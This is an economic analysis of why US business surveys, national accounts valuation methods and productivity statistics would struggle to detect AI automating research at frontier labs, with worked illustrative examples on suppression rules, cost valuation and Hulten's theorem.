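The standard Census question doesn't measure how much of a firm's work AI does, which is what changes inside a lab. The bureau collects more detail in an occasional supplement, which it ran for the second time between November 2025 and February 2026. It asked about 15 business functions, including research and development, and about the effects of AI on workers' tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often for sales and marketing. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had done so for only a small number of tasks.

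These are useful facts about ordinary firms, but a lab would tick the research and development box whether Claude drew a few charts or ran the experiments overnight. The question about replaced tasks is more informative, since a lab's answer could change as AI took over more of the work. But that answer would be one among 117,000, with no separate result for companies that build AI.

British officials have asked more about how deeply firms use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how frequently firms use it and what they spend on it. These measures would show a firm going from a tenth of its staff using AI to all of them, a change that would not show up in answers to the standard American question. At a lab where practically everyone already uses AI every day, the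 percentage of staff and the frequency would be close to their maximum, though spending could still rise.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, which shows that a high adoption rate can mean little. But the hours people spend using AI are a poor measure of AI that works without them. Agents at OpenAI already work more hours than its research staff, and a researcher who starts ten agents and goes home may report a few minutes of use.

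To detect automation at the labs, a survey would therefore have to include them reliably, measure something that can keep rising after a company first reports using AI, and publish results for a group small enough that the labs noticeably affect them. An existing Census Bureau survey meets the first two conditions reasonably well.

### What the survey of research spending can add

The United States has long surveyed businesses about their research and development spending. The Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, ran this survey together and have now folded it into the Annual Business Survey, according to the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). About 230,000 businesses receive the combined survey, and the law requires them to answer. Such surveys normally include the largest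 known research spenders automatically, so this one is much less likely to miss a frontier lab than the two-week survey is.

The answers are also in dollars, so a lab that raises its research budget from $5 billion to $10 billion has to report the increase. In a survey of AI use, it would answer yes both times. The spending figures matter beyond AI because businesses and nonprofit organisations account for nearly three quarters of American research spending, and statisticians use the figures to calculate GDP.

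A research budget records what a lab spent on research, not what it discovered. Two labs that each spend $5 billion a year would have identical entries, even if one used its models much as it did the year before while the other's models planned and ran so many useful experiments that it made two years' progress in one. A rise in spending also reveals little by itself, because the lab may simply have hired more people or trained a larger model.

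Automation could even make research look smaller. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents made much more progress than two human researchers, using about $18,000 of computing. The survey would count the computing bill and the researchers' pay, but not the progress. If such agents replaced expensive staff, a lab could make faster progress on a lower budget. More likely, it would spend the savings on further experiments, and its total spending would hardly change.

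The data also arrive late. Collection for 2025 began in May 2026. Newsroom America reports that the bureau didn't release a different annual survey, covering about 350,000 companies in 2024, until November 2026. A similar delay would put the 2025 research figures in late 2027. By contrast, the leap in Anthropic's results on speeding up training code took less than a year.

At least one survey has asked about the use of AI in innovation activities. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses*, a 2024 presentation by the Census economist Dinlersoz to a government advisory committee, lists such a question from the 2020 Annual Business Survey. Regularly asking companies how much of their research AI carries out would be more informative than collecting spending data alone. But labs might find it hard to answer consistently, because they do not agree on how to measure that share.

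### Why the most relevant figure may be unpublishable

Even if the labs reported everything accurately and on time, the bureau might not be able to publish the figures readers want. It promises businesses confidentiality, so it applies suppression rules and withholds figures that would let someone work out a single firm's data.

A published total can reveal what one firm spent even if no firm is named. Suppose three labs spend $80 million, $15 million and $5 million on a category of research, and the bureau publishes only the total, $100 million. The lab that spent $15 million can subtract its own spending to learn that its two rivals spent $85 million between them. If it knows that one of them is tiny, it can closely estimate what the other spent.

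A common test for whether to publish a total subtracts the two largest firms' figures from it and compares the remainder with the largest firm's figure. A larger remainder protects the largest firm by making the second-largest firm's estimate of its figure less exact. In this example, the total is 100 and the two largest firms account for 80 and 15, so the remainder is 5. If the rule requires a remainder of at least 10% of the largest firm's figure, which is 8 here, the agency withholds the total. The 10% is only an illustration, since agencies often keep the percentage they use secret.

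The same test would have allowed publication if the leader had been smaller. With spending of 40, 15 and 5, the remainder is still 5, but the rule requires only 4. If the leader then doubles its spending to 80 and the others spend the same as before, the bureau withholds the total, so outsiders can't see the change that would interest them most. A reader may notice the gap but can't tell from it alone why the figure is missing, because the bureau also withholds figures for other reasons. In the two-week survey, for example, it uses the letter S both for estimates with too much sampling error and for other quality concerns.

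When an agency hides one figure in a table, it usually has to hide a second so that readers can't work out the first. For example, if the table shows spending of $1,000 million for the whole software industry and $900 million for everything except the three labs, anyone can subtract to find that the labs spent $100 million.

Combining the labs' figures with those of other companies protects confidentiality but hides the change. If the leading lab's spending doubles from 40 to 80, the published total for the category rises from 960 to 1,000, or about 4%, which an ordinary good year for the software industry could also produce.

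Some agencies add small random amounts, known as statistical noise, to their figures so that they can publish more detail without exposing anyone. This has become harder to do in the United States. The Census Project's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that, according to many data experts, makes it difficult or even impossible for the Census Bureau to protect confidentiality while releasing useful figures on small groups. If the bureau cannot add noise to the figures for a handful of companies, it has more reason to withhold them.

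### Would the proposed questions help?

In September 2026 the Census Bureau asked for comments on extending the two-week survey. *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws, describes plans to repeat the AI supplement and move three AI questions into the regular questionnaire. Firms that use AI would report whether they use generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code), how AI has affected their total number of employees, and how it has affected new employees. The bureau is also considering publishing the supplement's results more than once a year.

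These changes would better measure how AI affects ordinary businesses, especially their hiring, but would add very little information about the labs. A lab would answer yes to the question about generative AI, as it does to the existing one. Its answers about employees would be ambiguous, since a lab whose models do more of the research might hire fewer researchers, or it might hire more because each can now direct a team of agents. The sample would also still rarely include a lab.

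The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a more ambitious proposal in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025). It argued that the two-week survey can show how widely firms use AI, but that the bureau needs spending data to measure how deeply they use it. It proposed that the annual survey ask for AI spending in dollars. One suggested question concerns the cost of developing and maintaining internal AI models, including staff time, computing and data. Another would separate AI for a firm's own operations from AI for its customers. A 2024 presentation by Dinlersoz, of the Census Bureau, had already mentioned possible questions about AI investment in the same annual survey.

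This would be a real improvement, because a lab's answer could keep rising long after the lab first used AI, and the questions would cover models that nobody outside the lab can buy. The think tank wants the survey to capture running costs as well as investment, but its question about internal models mentions only costs that a firm books as investment, so accounting choices could affect the answer. As with any measure of spending, a higher figure also would not necessarily mean faster research.

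If the figures were detailed enough to isolate work on frontier models, a few companies would account for nearly all of the money, so suppression rules would probably prevent the bureau from publishing the figures. The bureau also could not share the companies' answers with a regulator, because the law under which it collects them restricts their use to statistics. A government that wants to know what individual labs are doing would have to collect that information under another law.

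## How do the national accounts record AI research that a company does for itself?

Even when the Census Bureau cannot publish a figure for the labs alone, it can still include the labs' survey answers in a larger total. The research spending that a lab reports goes into the national accounts, the system of statistics that produces GDP. In principle, the accounts cover everything an economy produces, including a model that a lab builds only for its own staff, but it is hard to decide what such a model is worth.

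Statisticians value most products at the price people pay for them. If customers pay a lab $100 million for access to a model, the accounts record that access at $100 million. A model that only the lab's staff use counts as own-account production, the term for goods or assets, such as software, that a firm makes for its own use. Such a model has no price because nobody buys it, and statisticians can't easily use the price of a similar product, since an unreleased frontier model may well be better than anything on sale.

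Statisticians could instead estimate what the model will earn. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, values films, books and music this way, according to its handbook, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021). It lacks good information on what most of these works cost to make, so it estimates their future royalties and other revenue, subtracts the cost of selling them, and discounts the result at 7% a year. But unlike a film, an in-house model that helps researchers choose better experiments earns nothing directly, and nobody could say how much of the lab's later revenue is due to it.

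For software and research that firms produce for themselves, the agency therefore uses sum-of-costs valuation, which adds up what it cost to make something that has no market price. This is reasonable because companies know their costs much better than the value of their discoveries, and they presumably would not spend the money if they expected to get less back. Some projects fail and others succeed far beyond their cost, which may roughly balance out over thousands of companies. But the recorded value of a model then depends on what the lab spent, regardless of what the model can do.

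### When in-house work counts as investment

GDP leaves out products that businesses use up in making other products, because the price of the final product already includes their value. A bakery's electricity, for example, is part of the price of its bread. In-house research adds nothing to GDP in the year a company does it if statisticians treat it as this kind of expense, but it adds its full recorded value if they treat it as investment, as they would a new machine. The United States began counting software as investment in the late 1990s and research and development in 2013.

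*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a telecommunications company that builds its own AI application for customer service. The company does $50 worth of research to develop the AI, then builds the application, which is worth another $50. GDP rises by $100, although no customer has paid for anything. The research counts as investment in research and development, and the application as investment in own-account software. AI has no entry of its own because Highfill and colleagues do not regard it as a separate type of asset.

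Own-account software is harder to separate from research and development at a frontier lab. Own-account software means new or significantly enhanced programs that a business develops for itself. Research and development includes work on new products and more efficient ways of making things, as well as software originals that a company copies to sell or to build into other products. A model that helps only the lab's own engineers looks like own-account software, but the experiments that led to it look like research. A model that staff use for six months before customers can buy access could fit either category. The classification matters because the agency estimates the two categories differently, and one of the methods could miss most of a lab's spending on computing.

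### What the 2025 standard changes

Countries follow an international rule book, the System of National Accounts, so that their GDP figures are comparable. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition in June 2025, in its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). That edition is the first to deal with AI at any length.

The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the new edition's chapter on digitalisation, treats an AI system as a special type of software, even if the system also includes data and hardware, because software controls it. The draft encourages countries to report AI separately as an "of which" item, a line showing how much of their software investment went on AI. The IMF lists this line among the recommendations that statisticians endorsed for the new edition, and says it would let countries distinguish AI from other computer programs.

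A separate line for AI would help show how much companies invest in it, but it would not supply the missing price. Statisticians would still use cost to value a model that a lab builds for itself, as they do for other in-house software. According to a United Nations background note, applying the sum-of-costs method more consistently could by itself significantly affect estimates of GDP.

The new edition also counts the data that a company collects for its own use as an asset. The previous edition did not, although it could count a database built for sale as investment. Training data now count separately from the model if the lab can reuse them. If a lab assembles a dataset only to train one model and cannot reuse it, statisticians may include its cost in the value of the model.

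Under the draft's rule for programs that get better with use, statisticians do not record the improvement as investment, because it probably costs very little. They may assume that the program will last longer, which raises the estimated stock of software but not investment. This makes sense if investment is measured by cost, but it means that a cheap improvement does not appear in the investment figures, however much more the program can now do.

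National statistical offices are supposed to adopt the new edition in 2029 or 2030. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, it could be using the system for a year or more before the new categories are in general use.

### How the agency turns wages into investment

The agency has no list of the software that companies write for themselves, so it estimates the software's value from the pay of the people who write it. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this method for data that companies produce for their own use. The data estimates are still experimental, but they show the assumptions behind each step most clearly.

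The agency first chooses which occupations to count. For software, it counts programmers and systems analysts in selected industries. For data, it uses a much longer list that includes accountants, data scientists and court reporters. It draws up the data list using O*NET, an occupational database that describes AI researchers very vaguely, and then applies expert judgement.

It then estimates how much of their time these people spend creating the asset. For software, it assumes that programmers and analysts spend half of their time on new or enhanced software for their employer. For data, it calculates the share of online job advertisements in each occupation that ask for relevant skills, such as managing databases. It rounds the results to the nearest 5%, sets anything below 10% to zero and caps the rest at 90%. The resulting shares are 10% for software developers, 40% for data scientists,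 60% for database administrators and 90% for data entry keyers.

These shares are probably good enough for a national total, but they cannot reflect rapid changes in how people work. The method applies a single data-work rate to each occupation for every year from 1997 to 2024, and the share assumed for software is also fixed, at one half. An engineer at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, may now spend the day very differently from a programmer at an insurance company, and the method cannot account for this difference.

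Multiplying the number of employees by their average pay and by the time share gives the wage bill for the asset. The agency must then add pensions and other benefits, materials and services that the company buys, and the cost of using buildings and equipment. It does not ask each company for these costs. For software, it estimates purchased inputs from their usual relationship to pay, using mainly the Economic Census, and adds its own measure of capital costs. For data, it multiplies labour costs by a single scale factor, so that the whole calculation is

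investment = scale factor × sum over occupations of (employees × average pay × time share).

The scale factor comes from two industries whose work resembles the production of data: data processing and hosting, and computer programming and consultancy. The agency divides these industries' total output by their labour costs and averages the result over ten years. Santiago Calderón charts the yearly ratio on a scale from 1.5 to 2.25. A factor of two means that the industry has one dollar of other costs for every dollar of labour.

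Averaging over ten years steadies the estimates, but it also delays their response to a real change. Suppose companies in the two industries increase their spending on computing, so that the yearly ratio jumps from 2 to 4 and stays there. The scale factor would be 2.2 after one year, 3 after five years and 4 only after ten. A change at a few labs would barely affect even the yearly ratio, because that ratio covers both industries as a whole.

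The quarterly figures for own-account software are even cruder. The agency extends its last annual estimate using employment in four industries, including software publishing and computer systems design. If those industries hire more people, estimated investment rises. The estimate would not change if a lab produced more software with the same staff, and it would fall slightly if the lab replaced staff with AI.

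### Which deflators the agency uses

The resulting investment figure is in current dollars. To separate changes in quantity from changes in price, statisticians divide it by a price index called a deflator. If software spending and software prices both rise by 10%, the quantity is unchanged.

In-house ("own-account") software has no price, so the agency deflates it with its index for custom software. That index is a weighted average of packaged software prices, adjusted for improvements in quality, and an index of input costs, mainly the wages of programmers and systems analysts and the cost of what software producers buy.

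An index of input costs misses productivity gains when used on its own. If programmers' pay stays the same but they write twice as much good software, their employer's costs and the index don't change, so the quantity of software appears flat. The Bureau of Economic Analysis therefore subtracts some productivity growth from the input costs. According to the agency, its index for own-account software includes an explicit adjustment of this kind, based mainly on a productivity index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The deflators for research and development also include an explicit productivity adjustment. For research by software publishers and computer systems designers, the agency again combines packaged software prices with adjusted input costs.

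The accounts allow for progress in how efficiently companies write software or do research, but they use an average from elsewhere. For the experimental data deflator, for example, the agency takes the growth in the cost of labour and purchased inputs, then subtracts the average productivity growth of two comparison industries over the past five years. If costs rise by 4% and average productivity growth is 1%, the deflator rises by 3%. A company that spends 4% more then appears to produce about 1% more data, whatever happened to its own productivity.

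The price of packaged software is also a poor guide to an unreleased model, because it is based on products that software publishers sell. The agency's index for software as a whole fell by 1.8% a year from 2007 to 2022. That rate is plausible for office software, but AI has improved much faster at tasks such as speeding up training code.

### How research enters through surveys

For research and development, the agency starts from the spending that companies report, mainly in the official survey of business research, rather than from wages. It then adjusts these figures, for example by allowing for imported and exported research and by replacing the depreciation that companies report with its own estimate of the cost of using capital.

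This method suits a frontier lab much better, because the agency does not have to infer the lab's computing costs from the number of programmers. If the lab rents computing for its experiments, the rent is a research expense and enters the estimate directly. If it owns the chips, the agency's estimate of capital costs should capture at least part of the cost of using them.

The survey takes a long time, however, so the agency extrapolates the latest year from other data, including the research expenses in listed companies' annual reports. It does something similar for the latest quarters, and for its earliest quarterly estimate it uses judgement to continue the trend. A lab without listed shares does not publish such reports, so its spending may not affect the figures until the survey results arrive.

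The agency estimates software, research and data separately, so it has to avoid counting the same work twice. It counts software originals that a company develops for sale as research, not as own-account software. It also deducts the pay of programmers at computer systems design firms who write custom software for customers, because the accounts already include the sale of that software.

For data, the agency reduces the time shares. Suppose that people in some occupation spend 40% of their time on data, and that 20% of them mainly do research. The share for data becomes 40% × (1 − 20%) = 32%, because the other 8% should already be in the research figures. The agency makes a similar reduction for software. These corrections are sensible, but they rely on averages for whole occupations. At a frontier lab, the same person may prepare training data in the morning and change the training code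 in the afternoon, so the boundaries between data, software and research are largely a matter of convention.

### Two illustrative examples

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research staff and $7 billion on computing to develop a model for its own use. If the wage-based method counts all of the staff's time and uses a scale factor of two, recorded investment is $2 billion. The true cost was $8 billion, so three quarters of it is missing. If the agency counted only half of the staff's time, as it does for programmers in general, it would record $1 billion.

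The $6 billion is missing from GDP as a whole, even when the lab pays a cloud company for computing. If the lab rents all of its computing, and we leave out what the cloud company itself buys, the cloud company adds $7 billion to GDP. The lab adds its recorded output of $2 billion minus the $7 billion of computing it used, or −$5 billion. Together they add $2 billion. They would have added $8 billion if statisticians had valued the model at its full cost.

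These figures are invented, and they probably exaggerate the problem for the labs. The agency uses occupations to estimate software investment for whole industries, not for individual labs. More importantly, much of a lab's work should count as research, for which companies report their actual expenses. If the whole project counts as research and the lab answers the survey accurately, the accounts should include close to the full $8 billion.

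Now suppose the lab spends the same amounts the next year, but its models have become so good at research that it makes twice as many useful improvements to its training methods. Recorded investment is still $2 billion with the wage-based method and $8 billion with the survey of expenses. The table also includes a variation in which the lab replaces half of its research staff with AI and spends the savings on computing.

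| Illustrative figures, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2, same staff | Year 2, half the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Computing | 7 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Total spending | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Research results (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Investment recorded from wages | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Investment recorded from expenses | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the variation, the wage-based method records half as much investment in the year that research results double. This error is more worrying because one would expect a lab that automated its research to replace labour with computing. The survey of expenses records the spending correctly, but it can't capture the extra results either.

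The deflator hardly helps the accounts detect a gain in research productivity. Suppose the lab's input prices are typical and rise by 3% over the year, and the agency subtracts one percentage point for productivity. The deflator rises by 2%, so the accounts record about 2% less research for the same $8 billion. For them to record twice as much, the deflator would have to fall by half. That could happen only if statisticians already knew that this lab's research had become twice as productive, which is what outsiders want to learn from the figures.

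The lab's size relative to the national total also matters. In 2024, private investment in own-account software was about $97 billion. FRED's *Private fixed investment*, a series from the St. Louis Fed's economic database, puts private investment in all software that year at $693 billion. The lab's recorded $2 billion would be about 2% of the own-account total, while its full cost of $8 billion would be about 8%.

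Own-account software grew by 5.4%, or roughly $5 billion, in 2024 after adjusting for prices, according to DBnomics, which republishes the agency's tables. A new lab recorded at $2 billion would add less than half of an ordinary year's growth. If the full $8 billion were recorded, the lab would be visible in this category, but a reader of the national total would still see only that companies had spent more on software.

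The lab would be even harder to find in the new category for data. Santiago Calderón estimates that American businesses and governments invested $875 billion in own-account data in 2024, about nine times as much as businesses invested in own-account software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* reports that counting these data as investment would have raised average GDP growth from 2002 to 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points a year. A lab whose models generated most of their own training data might add very little to the investment total, because the method counts the pay of people who produce data.

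### Would a separate AI account help?

Highfill and colleagues discuss a satellite account for AI production. Their paper is a staff proposal for discussion, not an agency decision. Satellite accounts are separate sets of statistics that use the same methods as GDP but cover an area that the usual list of industries does not show. The agency already has one for the marine economy, which made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022, and one for the digital economy, which made up 10%.

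To build an account for AI, statisticians would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and calculate what that share contributes to GDP, employment and pay. The proposed account covers chip manufacturing, software for sale or in-house use, computer and data services, and research and development. The detailed tables behind GDP separate products as specific as three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they currently have no category for AI alone.

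The main obstacle is a lack of data. The official survey of business research first included questions about AI in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but it has not included them consistently since. Statisticians could use employment in related occupations to set an upper limit for AI software, buy figures from private firms, or use companies' financial reports, though these reports do not always separate American production from production abroad. For prices, they would probably need private data until government agencies collect their own.

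A new satellite account often takes years to develop and usually needs money from Congress or another agency. Highfill and colleagues warn that adding AI questions to government surveys would also take many years. Still, such an account could show how much companies spend on AI research and whether that spending is growing faster than spending on other research. The current accounts don't reliably show either.

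It would not show how much of the research AI does, and under sum-of-costs valuation it would still miss any gain in what a lab gets for its money.

Highfill and colleagues come closest to this problem in an example where a company pays $25 for an AI code generator and uses it to write software that it sells for $100. Any productivity gain should end up in the company's operating surplus, which is roughly its profit before depreciation, although statisticians cannot separate the gain from the rest of the surplus. The gain ends up there because a customer pays $100 however little the company spent on writing the software. If the company had written the software for its own use, the accounts would value it at cost, and the surplus would not include the gain.

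## How large must a speed-up in the labs be before productivity data show it?

Productivity statistics compare output in the national accounts with the labour and capital used to produce it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a courier firm buys faster vans and delivers 10% more parcels in the same hours, its labour productivity rises by 10%. Its TFP rises by less, because the firm now uses more capital.

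The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits the growth of American labour productivity into growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the contribution of capital per hour, and the contribution of changes in the workforce, such as more education. In 2025 these were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points, which add up to labour productivity growth of 2.2% apart from rounding. TFP is a closer measure of technical progress than labour productivity, but statisticians calculate its growth as the remainder that measured inputs do not explain, so it also includes economies of scale, better management and errors in the data.

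### From one lab to the whole economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how productivity gains at individual producers add up. According to Hulten's theorem, aggregate TFP growth is the sum, over all producers, of each one's sales weight times its own TFP growth:

aggregate TFP growth = sum over producers of (sales / GDP) × own TFP growth

The sales weight, which economists call the Domar weight, is a producer's sales divided by GDP. Suppose a lab sells $100 million of access to its models and spends all of it on staff, computing and other inputs. If its TFP rises by 1%, it can provide the same access using about $1 million less in inputs, which other firms can then use, so the economy gains about 1% of the lab's sales. Sales are the right weight even if most of the money goes to cloud companies, because the lab saves on computing as well as on its own staff. Since each producer's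 sales include the value of inputs bought from other firms, the weights of all producers add up to more than one.

Now suppose that the labs' combined sales are 0.3% of GDP and that their TFP doubles within a year. For changes this large, economists measure growth in natural logarithms, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.693. The aggregate gain is

0.003 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0021,

or 0.21 percentage points. If the doubling affects only an activity worth 0.1% of GDP, such as part of the labs' research, the gain is about 0.07 points.

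The theorem is exact only for small changes, so these figures are approximate. If customers buy no more AI than before, the labs' sales halve as prices fall, and the gain is closer to 0.16 points. If customers buy twice as much at the old price, the gain is about 0.31 points. Both figures use the average of the sales weights before and after the change. The theorem also assumes competitive markets, which is doubtful for an industry with a handful of leading firms.

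American GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so 0.3% of it is roughly $100 billion. The labs' revenues change quickly, but the calculation is easy to update because each additional $10 billion of annual sales adds about 0.02 percentage points to the gain from a doubling.

However, a lab that improves its models twice as fast has not necessarily doubled its TFP. Its research output doubles once, and if the lab keeps up the faster pace, its research productivity stays high but stops growing. The models it sells, though, keep improving at the faster rate. Suppose they normally do 50% more useful work each year for the same inputs. At double the pace they would do 125% more, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The difference in logarithms is 0.405, so labs with a sales weight of 0.3% would add an extra 0.12 percentage points to aggregate growth each year, provided they release the models promptly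 and statisticians measure the improvement in quality correctly.

### Would the national figures show a gain of this size?

The most widely quoted American productivity figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms. The sector makes up about 76% of GDP, so the labs are a somewhat larger share of it than of the whole economy. The gain of 0.21 points for the whole economy becomes about 0.27 points for the sector.

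Productivity growth varies far more than that from year to year. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has annual rates from −1.5% in 2022 to 3.0% in 2024. Quarterly growth is even more erratic, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. The September edition (2026) has annualized rates from −0.9% to 5.2% over that period.

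A single quarter of fast productivity growth is weak evidence about the labs, because the quarterly rate swings widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, up from 1.4% in the second. A year earlier, growth fell from 5.2% in the third quarter to 1.6% in the fourth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1%, as the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports. That is the same as the average rate since 1947.

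Revisions can also be as large as the effect itself. The bureau first put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but had cut this to 1.6% by September 2026. It raised the figure for 2024 by 0.2 points when better payroll data showed that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. This routine correction to hours changed one year's growth by nearly as much as doubling TFP at all the labs would.

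The figure for the latest quarter may also change again. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* and at 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. If the whole revision is in nonfarm business output and hours stay the same, the productivity figure rises by about 1.2 points, more than four times the labs' 0.27 points.

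Some errors are harder to correct. *Q1 2026*, a commentary on American productivity, points out that the records behind the payroll revisions omit unauthorised immigrants, although many of them are still working. Leaving out workers makes output per hour look higher than it is. If the records began omitting 400,000 of roughly 130 million employees, measured productivity would rise by about 0.3%, which is again the size of the gain from the labs.

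The table shows how the answer depends on the labs' size. The last column assumes that the labs' TFP doubles every year while their sales weight stays the same. It also assumes that growth otherwise varies around a known trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that detection requires average growth to be two standard errors above that trend.

| Labs' sales as a share of GDP | Approximate annual sales | Effect of a doubling on nonfarm business productivity growth | Years until it stands out |
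|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $30 billion | 0.09 points | About 480 |
| 0.3% | $100 billion | 0.27 points | About 53 |
| 1% | $300 billion | 0.9 points | About 5 |
| 3% | $1 trillion | 2.7 points | 1 |

These waiting times are rough. With a standard deviation of half a point, the wait would fall from 53 years to 13. But nobody knows the trend exactly. Labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 2.1% a year since then. That difference of 0.6 points is larger than the one the labs would make at 0.3% of GDP. *Q1 2026* puts the current trend at 2.5%.

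The labs' small size therefore explains well why their early gains would not show up in national productivity, but this explanation stops working as the labs grow. If labs with sales equal to 3% of GDP doubled their TFP in a year and statisticians measured it correctly, growth would rise from 2% to nearly 5%, which people would notice.

### Why research valued at cost can stay hidden at any size

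The table's figures depend on correct measurement, but a lab's in-house research is usually mismeasured. The national accounts value such research at cost, so its recorded output is the value of its inputs. If statisticians deflate both by the same input prices, recorded TFP growth is zero whatever the researchers achieve.

Official statisticians already accept this result for government. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, explain that general government has zero TFP growth by definition, because its output is valued at cost. If a ministry learned to process twice as many applications with the same staff and computers, its recorded output would not change.

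The official deflator for research includes a productivity allowance, which lifts recorded TFP growth slightly above zero. If the allowance is one percentage point and a lab's research productivity doubles, the accounts show log growth of about 0.01 instead of 0.693, or roughly one seventieth of the true gain.

This fraction does not depend on the lab's size. For research worth 0.1% of GDP, the true contribution to aggregate growth is 0.07 percentage points and the recorded one is 0.001. For research worth 3% of GDP, the true contribution is 2.1 points and the recorded one is 0.03, which is still too small to detect. A deflator that captured more of the gain would help only a little. If the deflator fell by 1.8% a year, as the index for all software did from 2007 to 2022, while input prices rose by 3%, recorded output would grow about 5% faster than inputs. Research worth 3% of GDP would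 then add about 0.15 points.

So cost valuation seems to be a much more serious obstacle than small size, at least while the better models stay in-house. Once a lab sells them, statisticians can use market prices instead of costs. Customers may pay more, or statisticians may notice that the same subscription now buys a better product and lower their price index. Otherwise the gain may appear as higher productivity at the firms that use the models, after they have had time to put them to work.

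Automation inside a lab can raise labour productivity without changing TFP. If a lab replaces half of its researchers with computing at the same total cost, its recorded research output stays the same but takes half as many hours, so output per hour doubles. TFP stays the same because the extra computing counts as an input. The rise in output per hour would be a sign of automation but not of faster progress, because it would be the same even if the research got no better. It would also be tiny in the national figures. If labs with 50,000 American employees replaced half of them, total US hours worked would fall by about 0.02%.

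### Does the productivity J-curve fit the labs?

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives an explanation that economists often use for weak productivity growth after a major invention. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI also have to redesign their work, retrain people and develop new products. Much of this investment never enters the national accounts, so measured productivity growth is too low while firms make the investment and too high when they benefit from it.

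A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. Recorded output drops to 90, so productivity seems to fall by 10%, although the firm has also produced a better way of working. In the second year, everyone is back at their usual jobs and the firm produces 115 units, so recorded productivity rises by 28%. If statisticians had counted the reorganisation as output worth 10 units, they would have recorded 100 and then 115, a rise of 15%. They would have attributed part of this rise to the new asset and only the rest to TFP.

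Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of this effect for earlier computer technology. After they adjusted for unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software, US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The effect was strongest for software. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because their model infers unrecorded investment from firms' stock market value.

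This pattern fits a frontier lab rather poorly. A lab invests mainly in research, and the accounts already count research spending as output. If a lab moves engineers from customer products to experiments, it loses some sales but gains recorded investment, so there is little reason to expect a dip in measured productivity. The accounts omit any value a discovery has beyond its cost. If the lab spends $8 billion on a model worth $20 billion, the other $12 billion doesn't appear until sales of the model bring it in. Measured productivity would therefore be flat at first and then rise too quickly. A dip is possible if the official estimate of research spending omits much of the lab's computing cost, as it can when it is based on wages.

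The J-curve fits the labs' customers much better, which makes productivity data harder to interpret. Low growth today could mean that AI is not very useful or that firms are still preparing to use it. If growth picks up in 2028, the cause could be reorganisations that firms began with the models of 2025, in which case the growth would be little evidence of how fast the labs are moving in 2028. But anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak growth should be able to point to the unrecorded investment.

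Samuels and colleagues in effect checked this for one kind of investment. They added the data that organisations collect for their own use to the American productivity accounts for 2002 to 2024. If the economy as a whole had been in the early part of a J-curve for data, adding it should have raised TFP growth. Instead, average TFP growth fell from 0.63% to 0.61% a year, because counting data as an asset increased measured capital by more than it increased measured output.

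TFP growth fell most in oil and gas extraction, computer systems design, computer and electronic products, and publishing, which includes software. It rose in several labour-intensive services, such as education and law. One reading is that technology firms built up their data early and were already benefiting from it, while other industries were still investing. But the estimates value data at cost, so they can't show whether it was worth more than that.

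### Do industry accounts do better?

Using data for individual industries solves much of the problem that the labs are small relative to the economy. Suppose the labs have sales of $100 billion, which is 10% of the sales of a $1 trillion industry. A doubling of their TFP would add 0.21 percentage points to TFP growth in the whole economy, but about 7 points in the industry, which would be hard to overlook.

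The labs may not all be in one industry. Samuels and colleagues use 63 industries, and a lab could plausibly belong to software publishing, data processing and internet services, computer systems design, or scientific and technical services. Part of a lab's work may also take place inside a much larger technology company. The more industries the labs are spread across, the smaller the effect of a speed-up on any one of them.

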